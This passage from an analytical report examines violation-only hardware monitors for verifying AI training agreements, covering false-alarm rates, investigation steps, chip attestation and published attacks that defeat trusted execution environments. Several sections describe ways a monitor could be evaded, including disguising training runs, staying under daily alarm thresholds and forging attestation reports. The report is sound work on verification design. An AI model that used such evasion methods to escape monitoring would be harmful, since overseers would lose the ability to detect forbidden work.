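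**Declared work.** A monitor could avoid some of this by checking a declaration instead of guessing. Kimpson's test with a current probe took this approach on an H200. It hid episodes of training inside work that the operator had declared as serving. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) checks the content of the work, as the computers in Cankaya's isolated room would. It found that unmodified inference software gives the same results down to the last bit if the verifier knows a short list of details about how the original calculation ran. Both experiments test whether a declaration is true, but a developer could truthfully declare something that the rules forbid, and the monitor would still need a way to recognise it.

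No published experiment tests whether a hardware monitor can enforce a rule about training data or purpose. Power readings are unlikely to be enough, since training the same model on equal amounts of poetry or virology text would draw about the same power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could add hashes of the training data to the receipts in which they record FLOP, so that a developer could later prove to an auditor which data it had used. Proving that a run did not use a certain type of data is harder, and they say only that it may be possible.

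*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme of weight snapshots in which inspectors rely on a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. A local monitor could in principle read it and send out only a verdict, but the monitor would then handle the developer's most valuable secrets.

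**Capability.** Hardware readings are even less direct evidence of what a model can do, so checking a rule about capability requires testing the model itself. A monitor could at most record that the developer ran an agreed test and that the model scored below a limit.

No public experiment has tested a violation-only monitor for AI training from end to end. Rahman and Tajdari classified recordings they had already collected. The program on the hobbyist's board comes closer because it runs beside the workload and automatically detects when a job starts and stops. However, it gives an estimate for every job, not only those that break a rule.

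*ShadowScope* (2025) describes a small on-chip unit that compares the chip's counters with a trusted reference and measures how far they deviate, with little effect on speed. The unit is meant to catch interference with a known program, but a developer's next training run has no trusted reference.

In a proper trial, one team would carry out lawful and forbidden runs on a cluster over several weeks and try to stop the alarms from getting out. A second team would receive only the alarms and would have to say at the end which weeks had no forbidden runs.

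## False alarms and what happens after one

Suppose a regulator forbids training on 10,000 chips that a developer has set aside for serving customers. Suppose also that the developer complies and that a local monitor sends an alarm for every 30-second window that looks like training. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows without training. Each chip produces 2,880 windows a day, so the 10,000 chips produce 28.8 million. At that error rate, the regulator would receive about 881,000 false alarms a day, or roughly ten a second.

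Now suppose that one window in 1,000 really is forbidden training. If b is the share of windows with a violation, r is the classifier's recall and f is its false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are true = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

With b = 0.001, r = 0.989 and f = 0.0306, about 3% of the alarms would be true. The regulator would receive about 909,000 alarms a day, of which about 28,500 would be true. The classifier misses very few violations, but lawful windows outnumber forbidden ones by 999 to 1, so most alarms come from the small fraction of lawful windows that it misclassifies. If only one window in 10,000 were a violation, about 0.3% of the alarms would be true.

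### Combining evidence before sending an alarm

A sensible regulator would not want an alarm for every suspicious window, so the monitor could combine evidence over time. A compliant chip in the example would have about 88 suspicious windows a day. If the errors were independent, the daily count would nearly always fall between 60 and 116. If the monitor sent an alarm only when a chip's daily count reached 150, there would be less than one false alarm a year across all 10,000 chips.

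Real errors cluster, because a lawful program that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next. In the extreme case, all of the 3.06% could come from 306 chips running an unusual program that the classifier always gets wrong. The classifier would flag those chips in every window, so waiting longer would not clear them. The error rate also varies with the hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested the classifier on one chip model at a time, its accuracy ranged from 95.1% on a laptop chip to 100% on two versions of Nvidia's A100.

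False alarms cluster in other settings too. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a security monitor for Amazon's cloud service in which about 90% of false positives came from three causes: legitimate users travelling abroad, automated software releases, and administrators working after hours. Measures such as letting users announce their trips addressed nearly all the known causes, but reduced the false-positive rate by only about 39%, from 6.7% to 4.1%. An AI developer could similarly announce maintenance or a new kind of workload, but the regulator would then learn about lawful activity, and a cheater could make the same announcements.

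The monitor could also combine evidence across machines. At any moment, about 306 of the 10,000 chips would look suspicious by mistake. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips would raise the total that look suspicious to about 1,260, which would be easy to see if the errors were independent. But a lawful software update on the same 1,000 chips might cause a similar jump. In the simulated data centre described earlier, watching for a full day kept false alarms to 0.1% per run. That result is encouraging, but a simulation includes only the kinds of lawful work its designers thought of.

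### What a higher threshold costs

The regulator could also demand stronger evidence for each window. For half of the alarms in the example to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.1% with no loss of recall. But raising the cut-off for the classifier's probability would also lower recall, because it would discard the violations with the lowest scores. Many of these would be disguised runs, since a disguise works by lowering the score. Rahman and Tajdari report their main error rates at a single cut-off, so it is unclear how many violations a regulator would miss by choosing a stricter one.

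A daily limit has a similar drawback. With an alarm at 150 suspicious windows, a chip that trained for less than about half an hour a day would usually escape notice. If all 10,000 chips did this at the speed used in earlier examples, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP of training in four to five months. A check across machines would probably catch this, because thousands of chips would look suspicious at once. It would be less useful against a small run on a few chips, which is where a per-chip limit matters most.

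Petrie and Aarne include rare false positives among flexHEG's design goals, to avoid disrupting developers, but they don't say how rare. The parties to an agreement would need a figure, expressed as false alarms per data centre per year rather than errors per window, because a monitor could classify 99.9% of windows correctly and still send more alarms than anyone could investigate.

### Clearing oneself without revealing the work

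Under violation-only reporting, a regulator that suspects a false alarm has no raw telemetry to check and knows little more than that the monitor reported a breach. The obvious way for an innocent developer to clear itself is to show what its chips were doing, which is the information the design was meant to protect. One false alarm could therefore lead the developer to reveal more than years of routine verdicts would. An unscrupulous regulator also has a reason to welcome false alarms, since each one is an excuse to ask for more information.

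Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could reproduce the false alarm with a minimal example of a different, compliant workload. If a new method of serving customers triggers the monitor, for example, the developer might write a small program with a similar pattern of calculation but no trade secrets, then run it in front of inspectors to show that the monitor flags it too.

Showing that a harmless program triggers the monitor would prove that the monitor can make such a mistake, but not that it made one on the day of the alarm. A cheater could find one such program and present it after every genuine alarm. The demonstration would be more convincing if it closely matched the readings from the original event, but the developer would then have to disclose those readings, and a closer match would reveal more about the secret workload. The developer must also work out what triggered the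 alarm, which is difficult when the decision comes from hundreds of decision trees.

The suggestion is more useful for preventing the next false alarm, because once inspectors confirm that a program is harmless, the monitor's designers can add it to the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari did something similar in their last round of tests, when they collected more examples of ordinary inference.

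A better way to clear a developer would be to check the real workload confidentially, for example in Cankaya's isolated room. The developer must have committed to hashes of its records before the alarm, or it could invent innocent records afterwards. Sending out the hashes continuously would go beyond violation-only reporting, but a secure device could store them on site, as in flexHEG's logging option. The regulator would then receive nothing until an alarm, and the developer would still have a way to prove its innocence.

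### Whether a bare label is enough

Work on automated compliance suggests that an alarm should contain much more detail. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes software with an Inspector, which checks whether an AI system complies with regulations, and a Mechanic, which repairs any problem. If the system complies, the Inspector need not report anything, as in violation-only reporting. But if it finds a breach, Marino and Lane argue that a label of "non-compliant" or a single score is not enough, because the Mechanic would have to repeat the inspection to find out what to fix. For a breach of the EU AI Act's rules on training data, the Inspector should probably name at least the dataset and the provision it violates.

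Marino and Lane's argument is about repairs, which are mainly the developer's job. A monitor could give the developer a full diagnosis and the regulator only a short alarm. They also concede that an Inspector operated by an outside auditor or regulator might not have enough access to give details. That limit doesn't apply to a local monitor with full access.

Petrie and Aarne warn that someone willing to cheat openly could keep changing a forbidden workload until it passed the scanner, and giving the developer a full diagnosis would make this faster. But an honest developer that receives no explanation may be unable to correct a real mistake or challenge a false accusation.

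The regulator also has to know what to investigate, so it needs more than a label. An alarm could identify the rule, the time and the chips involved, and include hashes of the relevant records, which would determine what evidence the developer must produce. This is probably the minimum anyone would need to act on an alarm.

### Cheating, a hardware fault or a software error

Even with the right records, an investigator may not be able to tell why something went wrong. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A record that fails to match its hash can look the same from outside whether the developer cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software wrongly flagged an unusual case.

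Treating every fault as cheating would destroy an agreement, but if every fault were excused, cheaters could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Some hardware faults are rare enough to handle by repeating the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies, one that found at most about 1 temporary memory error per billion device-hours and another that found at most about 30. At the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have about two errors in a 29-day run. If errors occurred independently at that rate, fewer than one run in 10,000 would have ten or more, so a developer that reported ten would attract suspicion.

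Permanent defects make such counts harder to interpret. A defective chip can give wrong results without triggering an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), these faults can corrupt calculations for long periods, or come and go with the workload, temperature or voltage. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a chip for more than three million simulator hours and found that the errors followed patterns instead of occurring independently. Ten errors from one chip are therefore much weaker evidence of cheating than one error from each of ten chips. Investigators could test a suspect chip, but an intermittent defect might not reappear during the test.

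Differences in rounding cause mismatches too. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that a neural network can give slightly different outputs even when the same chip runs it twice, and proposes accepting differences within set limits for each operation. This reduces false alarms, but a cheater can hide some changes within the limits. The exact replay in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* avoids this problem, and a developer can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

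Training is harder to repeat exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that a mismatch here proves nothing, because even an honest rerun on clean machines would give a different result. This is true of ordinary training, but it can be avoided. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

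*Verde* (2025) describes how to locate the source of a disagreement about training or inference. The parties compare hashes of saved versions of the model until they find the first step on which they differ, then narrow the dispute to a single operation within that step. A referee checks only that operation, so the developer might need to reveal very little. The software that makes results match across different chips had an overhead of about 60% in a test with a small Llama model. Finding the wrong operation doesn't explain why it was wrong, although an isolated error that gave the developer no advantage would point to a fault.

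Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. They would also agree in advance on a procedure in which the developer reveals more and more information until it is clear whether error or malice caused the problem. Cankaya has not designed this procedure and asks readers what the procedure could borrow from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

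### Investigating in steps

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The table's last column adds the likely burden of each on an innocent developer.

| Response | What it involves | Cost to an innocent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Questions, perhaps through a permanent joint commission | Staff time |
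| Focused investigation | More frequent checks of the suspect chips, sites or staff | Disruption |
| More intrusive verification | Tests that reveal more, then inspection by people | Some of its secrets |
| Precautionary pause | Some or all of the developer's AI clusters shut down | Lost computing time |
| Partial penalty | Part of a penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability | An undeserved punishment |

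It makes sense to start with steps that take little effort, because most alarms may be false. In the opening example, about 3% of alarms were true. If a second check caught 95% of real violations and wrongly flagged 1% of lawful work, an alarm it confirmed would have about a 75% chance of being true. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, so running a similar classifier on the same readings would add much less.

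The third response, in which people inspect the developer's records, is the first to weaken confidentiality. The inspection would start with employees of the developer who may already have access to the records. At the extreme, the verifier would read the developer's code, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that this would breach confidentiality. A developer who agrees to violation-only reporting therefore needs to know how much evidence would justify this step.

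Partial penalties are meant to stop a cheater from committing a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. They would be hard to justify if only 3% of alarms were true, since nearly all the punishment would fall on innocent developers. They become more reasonable after independent checks have ruled out the common faults.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise distinguishes the first monitors from "secondary verification", such as sending inspectors or reviewing logs, which is more expensive and more reliable. It lists which second checks to use, and in what order to escalate, as open research questions.

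### Who investigates, who pays and who can appeal

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the most detailed public answer to who would investigate after an alarm. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The inspected country would then have 24 hours to give access to the site. Both that country and the one that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, who would pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

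As written, the consensus rule would let either founding member block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any country, unless the council changes the limit. If every alarm led to an inspection, one false alarm a month at each of two data centres in the same country would exceed that limit. Triggering inspections automatically, as the Alva Myrdal Centre proposes, would avoid the veto but require a very low rate of false alarms.

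Nobody has settled who should pay for an investigation after a false alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the cost of focused investigations would encourage developers to avoid careless mistakes. This is a good reason to charge a developer for faults it could have prevented, but not for errors in the monitor. If developers always paid, those trying unusual methods would probably pay most, because a classifier is more likely to misjudge unfamiliar work. If the regulator paid for false alarms, it would have a reason to improve the monitor, but also to ignore weak evidence.

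It is also unclear whether work should stop during an investigation. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses in another calculation, pausing 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. The pause would show that no violation was continuing on those chips, but it would not rule out one on undeclared chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is often too drastic, partly because it disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that can slow AI workloads by varying amounts. This would make a mistaken alarm less costly, but it would bring back the risks of blocking.

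Developers would also need a way to appeal. The draft treaty provides for dispute resolution between states, but a company wrongly accused by its own regulator would need a domestic procedure. The tribunal hearing the appeal would have to see evidence the regulator had not received, perhaps through a confidential check like the one in Cankaya's isolated room. It would also need the monitor's original readings and the exact version of the rule or classifier that produced the alarm. If the monitor had deleted these records after the alarm, the developer would have little chance of proving that the alarm was false.

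## Attestation systems in service and how their security has held

A tribunal hearing an appeal against an alarm would need to know exactly which software the monitor was running. Attestation can establish this, and companies already sell it with AI chips and build consumer products on it. These products protect customers' data, partly by letting a customer confirm that a remote computer is running the software its operator promised. None of them checks whether an AI developer is obeying a rule, but a verifier would need the same confirmation about a violation-only monitor before treating its silence as a sign of compliance. The products' security record is therefore useful evidence of how reliable that confirmation is.

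### NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that prevents a data centre's owner from reading the data or models of customers who rent AI chips there. NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell.

The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's main processor keeps encrypted. That processor comes from Intel or AMD and must have its own TEE, currently TDX for Intel and SEV-SNP for AMD.

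NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each AI chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the chip starts and is attested. The chip loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, then sets up an encrypted connection with the virtual machine. For attestation, the chip signs a report on its hardware and firmware, and the processor contributes measurements of the virtual machine. An NVIDIA service compares the report and measurements with a list of known-good values. If everything matches, the customer can release secrets to the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts a model, and start work.

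According to NVIDIA, a chip that passes attestation is genuine and runs authentic firmware. The processor's measurements show which virtual machine started on it. The customer's data, code and model weights stay private. Gloria Z suggests that a company could let a treaty auditor request attestation reports from all its deployments without seeing users' data. But the auditor would depend on NVIDIA both to create the keys and to run the service that checks the reports.

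The number of chips in one protected group has grown. On Hopper, a customer can put eight chips in one virtual machine, but the data passing between the chips is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links too, for up to eight chips, so the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples would consist of 12,500 separate groups. The newer Vera Rubin system, which NVIDIA says is in full production, extends the protection to its whole rack. Attesting so many parts together is harder than attesting one chip. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists a June talk by NVIDIA on "the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs", along with their processors and switches, as a single system.

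The mode does not slow the chips much. In NVIDIA's tests on its Blackwell Ultra chips, it reduced the output of a large language model by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of the requests the chips were handling. These tests measured inference, so they don't show how much the mode would slow a large training run.

Some features that suit customers would hinder a monitor. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, but a verifier who relies on a year without violation reports needs to know that the same software ran all year. Confidential computing also switches off the chip's performance counters, since someone could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. The cheapest proposed on-chip meter would reuse these counters to count FLOP. A separate mode for software developers leaves them on but removes the protection against that kind of snooping. NVIDIA would probably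 have to create a mode in which only the monitor could read them.

NVIDIA also does not guarantee that the protected machine will stay reachable. Nertney and Mandakolathur list an operator cutting the network connection or the power as outside the system's scope, so a monitor on such a machine would still need the scheduled messages described earlier.

### Apple's and WhatsApp's private AI services

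Apple and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, use attestation to back up promises about their own services. An AI developer under oversight would similarly have to prove to outsiders what its own machines were running.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built around Apple's chips. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds the server's keys and prevents anyone from copying them. Apple issues a certificate for those keys after inspecting the server. The server runs only software that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while it is running.

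For every release of that software, Apple publishes the measurements in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. It promises to publish the software within 90 days. Before a user's device sends a request, it automatically checks that the server's measurements match a release in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. Independent researchers can study the published software to check whether it does what Apple promises. The request stays private even from Apple's staff, partly because the servers have no general-purpose logging. Only records of a type that Apple has specified in advance and reviewed can leave the servers.

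A developer would want a similar restriction on a violation-only monitor. Outsiders could read the monitor's code, confirm that it could send only an alarm, and then use attestation to confirm that the monitor was running that code. Apple has shown that a company can run a service with tightly limited outputs on a large scale. But a public method also helps cheaters, as with flexHEG's scanner.

Apple inspects its server hardware more carefully than attestation alone would require. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch, then checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer watches this process.

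In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA's chips and Intel's processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the service does not rely on confidential computing alone there. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the part of a system that must be trusted for the rest to be secure, such as a security chip and the key inside it. Apple introduced these protections gradually over the summer.

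WhatsApp's Private Processing lets users ask an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest replies. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that nobody outside a conversation, including Meta itself, would be able to read these messages. The servers use AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing, so the keys behind the attestation come from those two companies. WhatsApp's app checks the attestation report before it sends anything.

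According to NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed Meta's design, Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software images and of hashes of the instructions given to the model, and Fastly relays requests to Meta without revealing who sent them. Because Cloudflare keeps the log, it is harder for Meta to serve altered software to one person without leaving a record. An outside log would also help in a dispute over an alarm, because neither the developer nor the regulator could later misstate which version of the classifier was in force.

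### What a valid report can miss

A measurement is a hash of what a machine loaded when it started. It does not prove that a particular program ran, or that nothing changed afterwards. Gloria Z notes that an attacker who took control of the operating system after startup could replace programs or alter their settings. Apple limits this risk by blocking new code. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, starts each machine with a small program that enforces a measured list of settings and checks the attached AI chips before anything else happens.

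Hashes of AI models can mislead too. If a hash leaves out a property that affects the model's behavior, two models that differ in important ways could share the same hash. A verifier who had approved one would then accept the other.

A valid attestation report doesn't show that the software works well. A monitor with a faulty classifier would still produce a valid report. The report also covers only one protected machine, so it can't show that monitoring is complete.

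WhatsApp provides a well-documented example of an incomplete measurement. Meta commissioned two reviews of Private Processing, which produced 49 findings in total, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group reported 21 of them, and the security firm Trail of Bits, which spent 12 weeks on its review, reported the other 28. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of the 28 as high-severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational.

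Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most instructive problems from the firm's audit. The system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, and the measurement left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present. Either gap could have let someone who controlled the servers, such as a malicious insider at Meta, access users' messages while the attestation still came back valid. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain, and any change to the tables now alters the measurement.

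Two other high-severity problems were in how the app checked reports. It accepted whatever version the server firmware reported for itself, so outdated firmware with known weaknesses could have passed as current. The reports also included no proof that they were fresh, so someone who broke into one server once could have kept reusing its report indefinitely. The app now checks the firmware version against a certificate signed by AMD, and each report is valid for only one connection.

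Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It did not fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational, and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the issues came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, not from fundamental flaws in TEEs, but warned that other companies were likely to make the same mistakes.

Meta hired the auditors and fixed the serious problems, which is encouraging for an honest operator. A developer that wanted to cheat would keep quiet if its engineers discovered a setting that the monitor's measurement did not cover. The verifier would therefore have to choose the auditors itself and bring them back whenever the monitor's software changed.

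Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce Meta's software images from the source code. A hash identifies the finished program, but auditors mostly read the source, so unless they can rebuild the program and get the same hash, they have to trust whoever built it. Gloria Z describes using a trusted outside service to build the software and sign the result, which is easier but adds another party that everyone has to trust.

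### Attacks on the hardware

Even a complete measurement is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, has a poor reputation among security researchers, who have repeatedly extracted secrets from it. Some of these attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, needed only software, though Gloria Z notes that these could be fixed.

In a more recent SGX case, a researcher reported in March 2026 extracting an important key from Intel's Gemini Lake platform, which uses old, inexpensive processors. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked its latest fixes and recommended settings, and that the problem did not affect TDX.

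Three attacks published in autumn 2025 are more relevant to AI data centres because they defeated the memory encryption in server processors. All three required physical access.

| Attack | Products affected | What failed | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Protection of data in memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of data in memory | About $1,000 |
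| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Secrecy of keys, including keys that sign attestations | Under $1,000 |

The cost of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed the attack with British colleagues. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the cost of WireTap, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* gives the cost of TEE.fail. SecurityWeek also reports that TEE.fail undermined NVIDIA's attestation, which relies on the virtual machine that the Intel or AMD processor protects. When the processor's protection failed, the researchers could run AI work without that protection.

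Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, and repeats that Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD took the same position, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. Both companies had already given this answer about Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*.

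In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objected that such technology is supposed to withstand physical access. The chipmakers have a reasonable defence for ordinary cloud customers, since a cloud company locks its server rooms and has little to gain from stealing from its customers. But Schneier's objection is right for oversight, because the developer already has physical access and can take as long as it likes.

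A chipmaker can change its mind about which flaws to fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access and fell outside the company's promises. But KU Leuven's researchers think the weakness behind Battering RAM is in the hardware architecture, which a software update can't easily fix, so chips already in data centres may have it for as long as they are in use.

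NVIDIA uses a different threat model. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing should resist "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connection to a server's memory, but they treat "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. By that standard, TEE.fail was an attack that NVIDIA meant to stop, though it targeted a part of the server that NVIDIA does not make.

A more recent attack, from 2026, needed no physical access, so keeping people away from the servers would not have been enough to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* reports that the attack gave a malicious cloud operator access to the protected memory of AMD's virtual machines and let the operator forge the machines' attestation reports.

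Forged reports matter more to a verifier than leaked memory does, because a developer that reads the memory of its own servers mostly learns its own secrets. A developer that can forge reports can tell the verifier that a disabled monitor is running, and can also forge the "all OK" signals discussed earlier.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Commercial systems mostly guard against an operator that might cut corners, or an employee who does more than the company allows. The operator has a reputation to lose and usually wants the protection to work. Under a treaty, the monitored party may be a state with advanced laboratories, intelligence agencies and influence over chipmakers.

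Apple's defense against sophisticated attackers who gain physical access to a server protects users well, but it does not carry over to oversight. Apple routes requests so that nobody can steer a particular person's data to a compromised machine. An attacker who breaks into one server therefore gets only a small, random share of the requests, and breaking into many would be expensive and conspicuous. A developer that wanted to falsify its own reports would not be looking for anyone's data, and it could choose which servers to use for the forbidden work.

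The number of machines does help the verifier, though, because a frontier run would still require tampering with thousands of chips. At the prices in the table, the equipment would hardly be an obstacle, but the risk of exposure would be one, at least for a company. The published attacks do not show how many machines someone could alter before a colleague or an inspector noticed.

Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand will fund much of the improvement in these systems. Customers pay for private AI services, and the companies that sell them need the same things a treaty would: sound measurements and software that outsiders can audit. I see no reason to doubt the first part of this argument, but the commercial incentive weakens where a treaty most needs it.

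Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by securing its service against a hostile state. Busy staff also tend to neglect updates or skip checks that slow them down.

### Who makes the chip and who holds the keys

The verifier would still depend on the chipmaker even if every known flaw were fixed. Buyers can't see how the leading companies design and manufacture their chips, so they can't confirm that a chip isolates data or signs measurements as its maker claims. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. A treaty could give an inspector access to the factories, but then everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

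Verifiers trust an attestation report because its signature traces back to a certificate from AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. Anyone who obtained a chip's key, or who had the power to certify a new one, could sign a report about software that never ran, without having the chip. All three companies are American, so China would have to trust that the US government would never compel one of them to sign false reports, and would probably want some protection in case it did.

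Open designs are the main answer to the secrecy. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, the small component that checks a chip's firmware and protects its keys. Some products, including Chromebooks, already contain such designs. Ansari notes that flexHEG's developers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for their guarantee processor. Rival states could examine the same design for weaknesses. However, a published design does not prove that a factory followed it, and the rest of the AI chip would remain secret.

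There may not be much time to make the change. Ansari argues that hardware governance is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period could end about when the necessary research is ready.

Spreading trust over several key holders would make false reports harder to produce. Apple's arrangement in Google's data centres already does this, so a forger would have to defeat two vendors' roots of trust. How much this helps depends on how independent the vendors are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone can misuse any one vendor's keys. The chance of both failing is 0.25% if the two risks are unrelated, but may be close to 5% if one government could compel both vendors. Vendors in the same country are therefore a poor choice for a treaty, and each side would want at least one vendor that it trusted, as with the cross-checked computers in Cankaya's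 design.

In another approach, the vendor doesn't choose the key. A physically unclonable function derives each chip's key from tiny, random differences that arise during manufacture. Someone would still have to record which key belongs to which genuine chip, but both sides could watch them do it.

Guarded sites, which Cankaya's design also requires, deal with physical attacks more directly and could protect chips already in use. The locks and cameras in a commercial data centre belong to its operator, so they do not stop the operator. Guards would therefore have to answer to the verifier or to both sides.

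Ansari would instead lower the standard, requiring governance hardware to be tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses seals, cameras and inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material but can't physically prevent it.

Tamper evidence is a more realistic aim than an unbreakable chip, but the chips now in service do not provide it by themselves. KU Leuven says that an attacker could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving any trace. The evidence would have to come from something around the server, such as a sealed enclosure or a camera, and an inspector would have to check it. Apple does some of this in commercial service, using tamper switches and images of components. For oversight, the inspector would have to work for someone other than the company being inspected.

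## Systems in other fields that report only breaches

Four systems from outside AI resemble violation-only reporting. One is the tachograph, a monitor in heavy lorries and coaches in the European Union that approved outsiders must seal and inspect. The others are the emissions diagnostics in cars, Apple's abandoned plan to look for illegal images on phones, and the instruments that scientists have built to check nuclear warheads without revealing their design. Besides alarms, each system gives outsiders some sign that the monitor is working.

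### The tachograph

EU law limits how long professional drivers may drive without a break, and both drivers and their employers can gain by exceeding the limit. A tachograph therefore records the vehicle's speed and distance and identifies the driver from a personal smart card the driver inserts. Under *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, newer models also store the vehicle's location at the start and end of the working day, at borders, during loading and unloading, and after every three hours of driving. The device warns the driver shortly before the limit and again on reaching it.

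Very little of this data leaves the vehicle while it is on the road. Newer tachographs can transmit data to roadside officers as the vehicle passes, but only when the officers' equipment requests it, and the law restricts the reply to 12 items. Most are possible signs of manipulation, such as the latest attempt to breach the device's security, the longest interruption in its power supply, or driving without a valid card. Officers must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests manipulation or misuse. If they stop the vehicle and can't confirm the suspicion, they must delete that data too.

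The law forbids automatic fines or penalties based on the remote message. An officer may use it only as a reason to stop the vehicle and check, so a false alarm delays an honest driver. The regulation also doesn't rely on the device to determine who is to blame. It defines an "event" as abnormal operation that may result from attempted fraud, and a "fault" as abnormal operation that may result from a malfunction. The officer has to establish the cause, and can do so because the authorities may read everything stored in the tachograph at any time.

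Drivers and transport companies are the most likely to tamper, since they have the device with them all day. EU lawmakers clearly expect some to try. Approved workshops must seal the device and its vulnerable connections, and inspect it at least every two years, partly to look for manipulation devices. Manufacturers must keep testing their products for weaknesses. Anyone who breaks a seal to repair the vehicle must keep a written explanation on board, and a workshop must replace the seal within seven days. These precautions suggest that tampering is a persistent problem, but they don't show how common it is. Counts from roadside checks don't show this either, because they include only the manipulation that officers found.

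Transport companies must accept the device to operate legally. Kliché and Gandras add in *Tachograph EU Regulation 165/2014* that companies can expect fewer roadside checks in return. Both work for Continental, which sells tachographs, but the benefit is plausible because officers who can pick out suspicious lorries have less reason to stop the others. The authorities may still stop vehicles at random, whatever the remote message shows.

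The tachograph is not strictly violation-only, because it also responds when the lorry has broken no rule, giving at least the registration number and speed. Officers who can see a lorry therefore have reason to be suspicious if its tachograph doesn't respond. A verifier looking for undeclared AI chips can't see the chips, so it wouldn't notice a missing response.

### Emissions diagnostics and Volkswagen

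Car diagnostics come closer to an alarm-only design. In the United States, new cars have had to carry a standard diagnostic system since the 1996 model year. It tests the parts that control exhaust emissions, such as the catalytic converter, while the car is in use. If a part has deteriorated so far that emissions could exceed a set multiple of the legal limit, often 1.5, the system stores a fault code and turns on a warning light. For most faults, it does this only after finding the problem on two separate trips, which filters out some false alarms, and the rest usually lead to a garage visit.

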